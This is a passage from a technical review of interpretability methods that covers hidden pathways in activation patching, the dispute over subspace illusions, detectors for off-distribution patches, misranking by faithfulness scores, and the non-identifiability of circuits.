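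Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a small network with four activations, h₁ to h₄. Examples of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and examples of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network answers A if any of them is active. The third unit outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is inactive on all four examples.

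To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B example becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third unit, and the network answers A. The second B example also changes to A, but through the first unit, which class A normally uses. The patch therefore succeeds every time, but half of its successes don't show how the network recognises class A.

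A change can also be harmless in the contexts tested and harmful elsewhere. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third class, C, and an input that represents context. The network normally outputs C only when that input is at least 1, but after the patch it does so from 0.75 upwards. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this dormant change, and nobody can test every context.

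Their partial remedy is the counterfactual-latent loss, an extra term in the training of DAS. Suppose a swap should leave an activation that represents a particular combination of values. The target, h_CL, is the average of natural activations that do represent that combination, and the loss for a patched activation ĥ is

L = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task, training on this loss alone cut divergence along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. The loss can't be used on an ordinary ablation, which has no learned part to train. The nearest equivalent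 there is to choose a better replacement value.

### The dispute over subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the best-known example of a hidden pathway, in a study of patches along a single direction. Its toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The input reaches the output only through h₃. The first value, h₁, is disconnected because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second, h₂, is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

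Now we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant values. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the x = 5 run, even though the patch didn't change the third value, which is the one the network actually uses. Instead, the difference in the disconnected value between the two runs changed the dormant value.

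Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On IOI, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers information about whether the right name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes little to the task. DAS nevertheless found a direction in its hidden layer that seemed to carry this information. The table compares it with a direction in the residual stream just after that layer. Each number is the percentage by which the patch lowered the logit difference, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

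| What the experimenters patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The hidden layer here has 3,072 values and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, and some of them will correlate with whatever passes through the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues even found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

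Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a large disconnected part. In the toy network, they split the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect, so the test would wrongly reject the genuine direction.

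The 20% figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction with a unit vector, and rescaling the remainder to unit length restores the whole effect. But this network has only one output, so every direction has the same remainder apart from its length, and the misleading direction also keeps its whole effect after rescaling. The toy network is too simple for the test to separate the two directions, so the IOI results are better evidence.

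Wu and colleagues also dispute those results. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. The objection is stronger for a second experiment, on factual recall, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it could easily be specific to that pair.

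Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and that a patch along one direction merely separates them. They think this unlikely, since the directions appear even with random weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) sides with them. Patching the whole activation leaves the dormant part unchanged, so the paper concludes that the network itself does not produce the effect. That seems right for claims about how the model normally works, but if the claim is only that a direction can control the output, it doesn't matter that the pathway is normally inactive.

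### Why distance is not enough

Distance from the natural distribution can't separate harmless from pernicious divergence. A large move is harmless if it follows a direction that every later component ignores, while a tiny move just past the largest natural value can activate a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, fits a Mahalanobis distance to clean data. It labels a distant patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. This is a reasonable warning, but a genuine patch should also have a large effect, and a small effect on the tested prompts could hide a change that appears only on other prompts.

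Testing how well such checks work requires cases where the right answer is known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit reads one direction of a later MLP's input and fires only if the value exceeds the highest value on any benchmark prompt by a set margin, so the models' normal behaviour stays the same. After a patch produces the expected answer, they switch the planted units off. If the answer changes back, the patch succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

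They ran about 1.4 million patches on subject–verb agreement and on choosing "he" or "she". Some planted pathways used new units or drove existing neurons outside their normal range. Others spread their influence over 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so only the combination was abnormal. The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one. Chance is 0.5, and the ranges cover different models, tasks and pathways.

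| Detector | What it measures | Some units out of range | All units in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | distance to the closest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA | distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis | distance from the mean, adjusted for covariance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Null-space test of Grant and colleagues | whether the abnormal part changes the output on other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
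| Downstream distance | how abnormal later MLP activations are | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping | how much of the decision depends on out-of-range activity | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | the same, after moving later activations to nearby natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first two detectors are often worse than chance because wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, whereas the genuine mechanism often needs a larger change. In a synthetic network, with thresholds set to catch 90% of pernicious cases, the three distance measures also flagged 93–100% of harmless null-space changes, while the null-space test flagged 4% and clamping flagged none.

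The clamping method, hidden-pathway contribution, reruns the patched model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer. If LD is the logit difference after the patch and LD′ is the logit difference with clamping, the score is

max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD′)) / (median natural |LD|).

A score of 1 means that clamping reduced the logit difference by as much as its typical natural size. The high AUCs in the first column are partly a result of the setup, because clamping a new unit that is always inactive is almost the same as switching it off. The second column is more informative, and no detector is reliable there. The method also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and later components may compensate for the clamping.

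### How often the wrong mechanism wins

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* argues that off-distribution activations usually hurt performance and matter only if the circuit depends on the replaced components. If so, they should seldom make a bad circuit pass. For a fixed intervention, Liu and Chen's evidence mostly fits this. In unmodified models, out-of-range activity contributed more than a typical natural logit difference to at most 0.8% of successful standard patches. However, in planted pathways, the same measure detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when units went out of range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in range. It could therefore miss unnatural combinations of in-range activations even if they were common.

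Searching for an intervention can raise the chance of pushing the model off-distribution. When planted pathways with out-of-range units were available on the pronoun task, 81–100% of DAS's successful patches relied mainly on them. The share was 0.2–7% on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, penalising abnormal downstream activity cut the share from nearly all to under 5%, and the patches still succeeded 87–89% of the time.

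Liu and Chen also made DAS search outside the model's main signal, without planting anything. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, it succeeded 2,232 times when only the strongest component and the original DAS direction were excluded, and none of these successes relied on out-of-range activity by their measure. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can extend over many directions. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement did rely on out-of-range activity by the same measure, so Makelov and colleagues' worry may apply there.

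These experiments change one activation at one token position, so they provide little evidence about keep-only tests that replace most of a model. They do suggest that more care is needed when a method fits a direction, a replacement constant or the choice of components to the keep-only score. Optimising that score does not favour the natural mechanism over another that scores equally well.

Tests of input attribution raised the same problem earlier. These tests delete the pixels or words that an explanation marks as important, and accuracy may fall because the altered input is unlike the training data, even if the deleted parts were unimportant. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining image classifiers on the altered images, and Hase and colleagues examined the problem for text models in 2021. Retraining is less useful for testing a circuit, because it could change the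 circuit.

### What to measure and report

Under resampling, each replaced activation looks normal on its own, so it is more useful to measure distance on the combined input that the circuit's components receive. A paper should name the natural prompts it used as a reference and give the distances of held-out clean activations as a baseline. It should also report the distance for random circuits of the same size. If the random circuits are equally far off-distribution and fail the faithfulness test while the proposed circuit passes, general disturbance from the ablation doesn't explain the difference.

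A circuit's failure is ambiguous if its inputs are far outside the natural range, so the researcher should repeat the test with a replacement value that disturbs those inputs less. Failure with ordinary-looking inputs is stronger evidence against the circuit.

If the score passes, the researcher should still check the mechanism. They can clamp later neurons to their natural range and report how much of the score remains, though this misses unnatural combinations of activations that are each within range. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and repeating the intervention in different contexts. For a learned direction, the researcher should also report its effect on held-out prompts, its effect without the disconnected part, and the effect of patching the whole component.

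## Choosing between circuits of the same size

A circuit discovery method often returns a different circuit for each random seed or setting, and researchers tend to keep the one with the highest faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether that circuit is better than the others.

They compared only circuits of equal size and measured each in two ways. The first measure, F, is the faithfulness score. For a circuit S and a type of replacement value a (resampled, mean or zero),

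F_a(S) = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's, with the complement ablated using a).

The average runs over 100 validation prompts, and a higher F is better.

The second measure, Q, is the standard for judging F. It is the percentage of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, even when the model is wrong, over 100 separate test prompts. For year completion, which the paper calls Greater-Than, Q is instead the percentage of valid answers. Q always uses resampled values, even when F does not.

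Suppose circuit B has a higher Q than circuit W. The score F_a misranks the pair if F_a(W) > F_a(B). The deficit, Q(B) − Q(W), is how much agreement a researcher loses by choosing the circuit with the higher score.

### Swapping components in known circuits

To test the score without using a search algorithm, Geng and colleagues edited published circuits for IOI, year completion, Docstring and acronym prediction. They replaced between one component and 75% of each circuit's components with an equal number from outside it, making 30 random versions at each level. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the score misranked.

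| Task | Two edited circuits: resampled | mean | zero | Published against edited: resampled | mean | zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 | 4.4 | 33.9 | 3.9 |
| Year completion | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 55.6 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 29.3 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 5.8 |

With zero ablation, the score did worse on year completion than a coin toss, which would misrank at most half of the pairs. The circuits that scored higher there had a Q about 26 points lower on average than the circuits they were compared with. The 30 edited circuits with half their edges swapped had an average Q of 56%, compared with 99.7% for the published circuit, yet 26 of them scored higher than it did. Zero ablation did better than mean ablation on IOI, where it misranked 3.9% of comparisons with the published circuit and mean ablation misranked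 33.9%.

The same experiment on ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits, gave misranking rates of 0.7–16.3% for pairs of edited circuits with resampled values. On one of these tasks, the known circuit always outscored the edited ones, but the score still misranked 4.5% of the pairs of edited circuits, with an average deficit of 11.6 points. A score that ranks the correct circuit highest can therefore still misrank imperfect ones, which are usually what a researcher has to choose between.

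### Circuits from four discovery methods

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and cut every resulting circuit to the size of the known circuit. They compared circuits only within the same task and method. The table gives the percentage of circuit pairs that were misranked on the four pretrained-model tasks.

| Method | How it chooses edges | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
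|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (edge attribution patching) | estimates each edge's effect from a slope and keeps the largest | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | does the same with slopes averaged between the corrupted and clean inputs | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | deletes edges one at a time if the output barely changes | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | learns by gradient descent which edges to keep, with a penalty on size | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

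Across the four methods, the score misranked 18% of all these pairs with resampled values, 28% with means and 41% with zeros. With zeros, it did little better than a coin toss, which would misrank about 42% because about 15% of the pairs had equal Q and could not be misranked.

Other measures did not solve the problem. With resampled values, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of the pairs and the probability difference misranked 17.6%. When each pair is counted once per replacement value, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and 144 of those had deficits of at least five points. On InterpBench, all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 3,019 of 45,267 comparisons.

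The two difference measures disagree with Q partly by definition, because a circuit scores better on them when it outperforms the model but usually scores better on Q when it copies the model's mistakes.

### Whether the favoured circuit is really worse

Q also comes from a keep-only test, with resampled values, so it doesn't measure the circuit in its normal surroundings. When F uses zeros, a misranking means that two kinds of ablation disagree, but we can't tell from it which is right. Zeros also erase constant signals, so the two tests can rank circuits differently for good reasons. The 53.4% on year completion is therefore strong evidence that rankings depend on the replacement value, but weaker evidence that the circuit with the higher score is the worse account of the model.

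The misrankings with resampled values avoid this problem, since F and Q then use the same kind of ablation. But KL divergence and agreement can still legitimately rank two circuits differently. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit A gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and circuit B gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Only B agrees with the model's answer, so B has the higher Q. The KL divergence is 0.007 for A and 0.69 for B, so A has the higher F. This counts as a misranking under the definition above, even though A's output is clearly closer to the model's on this prompt. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree and that Q tests behaviour, not whether the circuit has the right mechanism.

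Many of the deficits are also tiny. Most of these tasks have 100 test prompts with three resampled versions of each, so one answer changes Q by a third of a point. Among the discovered circuits that the score misranked with resampled values, the median deficit was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300. If a circuit agrees with the model 98% of the time, the standard error of its Q is roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on how similar the three results for each prompt are. Using the same prompts for both circuits can reduce the error in their difference, but many of these pairs might still change order on new test prompts. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a deficit of five points or more.

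Multiplying the misranking rate by the average deficit gives the average loss in Q from choosing by the score. For the discovered circuits, this loss is about 0.25 points per choice with resampled values, 0.6 with means and 2.3 with zeros. The edited circuits give better evidence of serious errors. On the pretrained-model tasks, 333 of their 2,879 misranked pairs had deficits of at least five points even with resampled values. KL divergence under resampling therefore seems adequate for rejecting most poor circuits but unreliable for choosing between two good ones.

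### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues suggest that misranking comes partly from context distortion, their term for how ablating the complement changes the circuit's inputs. This resembles the off-distribution problem described earlier, but the concern here is that the replacement values may disrupt one circuit more than the other. The score could then favour the less disrupted circuit over the more accurate one.

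To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the discovery experiment. Each pair had a deficit of at least half a point, and the score misranked it on both the validation and the test prompts. They then restored the full model's normal signals on some connections outside the circuits, left the circuits and all other replacement values unchanged, and checked whether the score now favoured the circuit with the higher original Q.

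They grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them, and tried restoring 80%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, with ten random subsets at each level, for up to 50 attempts per pair. A repair counted only if the same subset corrected the order on both the validation and test prompts. They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that the score had misranked with resampled values. At the 5% level they repaired 60 pairs, typically by restoring 17 connections into a single component.

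The test prompts show that the repairs are stable, but not that restoration favours the right circuit. A subset that reverses the order for arbitrary reasons would also tend to do so again on similar prompts. At the 80% level, at least one of ten subsets worked for 92 pairs, but a success rate of 22% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

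Geng and colleagues do not report running the same search on correctly ranked pairs as a control, and they say they ran no matched random controls. If restoration reversed correct rankings just as often, it would show that close rankings are fragile rather than that normal signals correct them. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a restored signal may supply information the circuit would not compute on its own. The experiment does show that the ranking can depend on a few signals outside the circuits.

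### Random circuits and unselected edges

Researchers often check a circuit by comparing it with random circuits of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) applied this check to a copying task. The prompt contains five random words followed by a sixth, then repeats the five, and the model must predict the sixth. The team used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit outperformed all 100 random circuits with the same number of edges.

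Beating these random circuits is a weak test, because their edges did not have to connect and many of the circuits may have had no useful route from input to output. Shi and colleagues used complete random paths, which is a fairer comparison. Even then, beating random circuits shows only that the choice of edges matters, and two rival circuits will often both pass.

EAP-IG, another discovery method, recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. This result covers only one task and one way of selecting edges from the EAP-IG scores, so it does not show that ACDC is better in general.

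Bayat Makou and colleagues also show how a test can give a circuit credit for edges it does not contain. An edge-level evaluation sends clean activations only along the selected edges, while a source-level evaluation sends them along every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected outgoing edge. The researchers compared the two on the edges that ACDC selected under all five sets of prompts they used. In the largest model, these edges had an accuracy of about 0.12 at edge level and 0.97 at source level. In the smallest model, the two accuracies differed by 0.22.

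The effect does not always go in this direction, since Miller and colleagues got higher scores on IOI from ablating edges than from ablating nodes. Either way, source-level evaluation is a poor way to choose between edge circuits, because it gives two circuits with different edges the same score if those edges start from the same components. It can also help one circuit much more than another with the same number of edges, because one may draw its edges from many more components.

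A researcher can also make the opposite mistake by testing a circuit of nodes as if it were a circuit of edges. When Geng and colleagues converted the InterpBench circuits, they had to keep every outgoing edge of each node to reproduce the original results. For one task, this increased the number of edges from the 30 listed to 587.

### Worst-case prompts

Two circuits with similar average faithfulness may fail on different prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst failures of three published circuits. For each task, it combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs on all million pairs.

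| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Year completion | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 14.64 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of less than one in two million. Many of the worst IOI prompts involved someone giving a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset had only eight objects, so the circuit might do equally badly on untested ones.

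The year-completion circuit did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Most of these cases combined a late year such as 94 in the clean prompt, which leaves few valid answers, with an early year such as 01 in the corrupted prompt, which allows almost any.

The corrupted prompts caused some of the failures. Seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit then predicted "file", which was not in the clean prompt. This spoofing shows that excluded components can strongly affect the answer, but not that they normally do so on the clean prompt. The test was also harsher than the usual one for IOI, because the corrupted prompts could differ in the object and place as well as the names. The high mean of 5.15 suggests that this mismatch hurt the circuit on ordinary prompts too.

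To compare two circuits, one can run both on the same pairs and compare a high percentile. The maximum is less suitable because it tends to grow with the number of pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show how many samples are needed to estimate a percentile. The 99.5th percentile of a sample can serve as an upper estimate of the true 99th. It is too low only if at least 99.5% of the sampled values fall below the true 99th percentile, and the number that do follows a binomial distribution. With 1,049 independent pairs, the estimate has a 95% chance of being high enough. They suggest treating their own million pairs as about 1,000, because the pairs reuse the same prompts and so are not independent.

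### Circuits that exploit the score

The more directly a method optimises a faithfulness score, the more likely it is to find a circuit that scores well for the wrong reason. This risk arises in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a program that removes edges from GPT-2 small. Training rewarded the program for making the circuit smaller and penalised it if faithfulness, the KL score 1 − D(C)/D(∅) defined earlier, fell below a target.

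Khadka checked whether the resulting circuits contained the components that earlier researchers had identified by hand. The other two checks were the removal test and replacing each circuit with the same number of random edges.

On seven tasks not used in the program's training, faithfulness was between −0.05 and 0.04 with the circuit removed, and 0.00 for random circuits. Six of the tasks had named components for comparison. The circuits contained all of these components on four tasks and missed one on each of the other two (11 of 12 and 7 of 8).

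These results make it unlikely that the program had found a meaningless set of edges with a high score. But a circuit could pass all three checks and still contain many unnecessary edges alongside the real mechanism. The circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges, enough to involve a large share of the model's 156 components, so some of the known heads might be present by chance. Comparing the recovery figures with those for random circuits of the same size would help show how likely that is. For predicting a gendered pronoun, ACDC exceeded a faithfulness of 0.9 with 67 edges, while Khadka's circuit still had 390 after extra training on that task.

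### When several circuits pass

Better tests sometimes still leave several candidate circuits. Researchers call an explanation non-identifiable when more than one explanation meets the criteria for validity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

One network computed XOR from two inputs, using two hidden layers of three neurons. When each circuit was run on its own, without the rest of the network, 85 gave the right answer every time. An interpretation of a circuit treated each neuron as a logic gate whose output matched the neuron's activations, and each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average. These can be different algorithms. For example, one way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether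 the first is true and the second false, or the reverse, which uses different intermediate steps.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

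The counts partly reflect a lenient criterion. Méloux and colleagues accepted any circuit that gave the right answers on its own, without also requiring the behaviour to fail when that circuit was removed. Adding a harmless edge to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit, so some of the 85 may differ only trivially. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates, but they found that size alone did not single out one explanation. They also question whether to prefer a circuit that is only slightly smaller than another when the two describe completely different algorithms.

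*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 post in the series "Which Circuit is it?", applied four stricter tests to circuits in another tiny network. Several circuits tied with perfect scores on the removal test and on restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. The other two tests, keep-only and restoring the complement, change everything outside the circuit, and both singled out the same set of neurons.

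However, versions of that circuit with the same neurons but different edges all scored the same. This is unavoidable if the tests swap the activations of whole neurons, for the same reason that source-level evaluation cannot distinguish edges. Tests on individual edges might separate some of the versions. One toy network can't show how often the four tests would decide between circuits of the same size in other networks.

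### Different circuits or one mechanism

This may mean that a published circuit is only one of many possible explanations, and that passing a faithfulness test is weak evidence for its details. The opposing view is that the variants are incomplete or redundant descriptions of one mechanism.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the best evidence for the second view. The 75 copying circuits came from prompts with words of different frequencies, three for each of five conditions in each model. In the largest model, two circuits from the same condition shared an average of 38.5% of the edges found in either one, and circuits from different conditions shared almost as many, 36.6%. Yet a circuit extracted from one sample of words worked about as well on another sample from the same condition.

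Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved results on the other conditions' prompts 81–97% as much as on their own condition's, depending on the model, which suggests that they weren't specialised. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

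They also tested whether their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the models used different components for each rule. They then applied the same analysis and found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

The copying circuits were not fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits from frequent words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rare words, while circuits from rare words reached 92.1% on frequent ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. They did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. Equal accuracy also does not prove that two circuits use the same algorithm, as the XOR networks show.

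The two views are compatible if they concern different claims. The copying experiments support the claim that the circuits share a mechanism, in which some heads attend to the previous word and others use that information to find what to copy. At least 85% of the edges in this part of the circuit appeared in every condition. The experiments give much less support to claims about individual edges, since only 1–2% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in all three extractions. A researcher can separate the shared mechanism from the less reliable edges by repeating the extraction and keeping the edges found in most runs, which also raised accuracy by about five points in these experiments.

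If the surviving circuits still imply different algorithms, the next step is to look for an input or intervention on which those algorithms would produce different outputs, and test it on the full model. Méloux and colleagues point out that some researchers may not need this test, because two explanations can be equally useful for predicting or controlling a behaviour even if only one describes how the model produces it.
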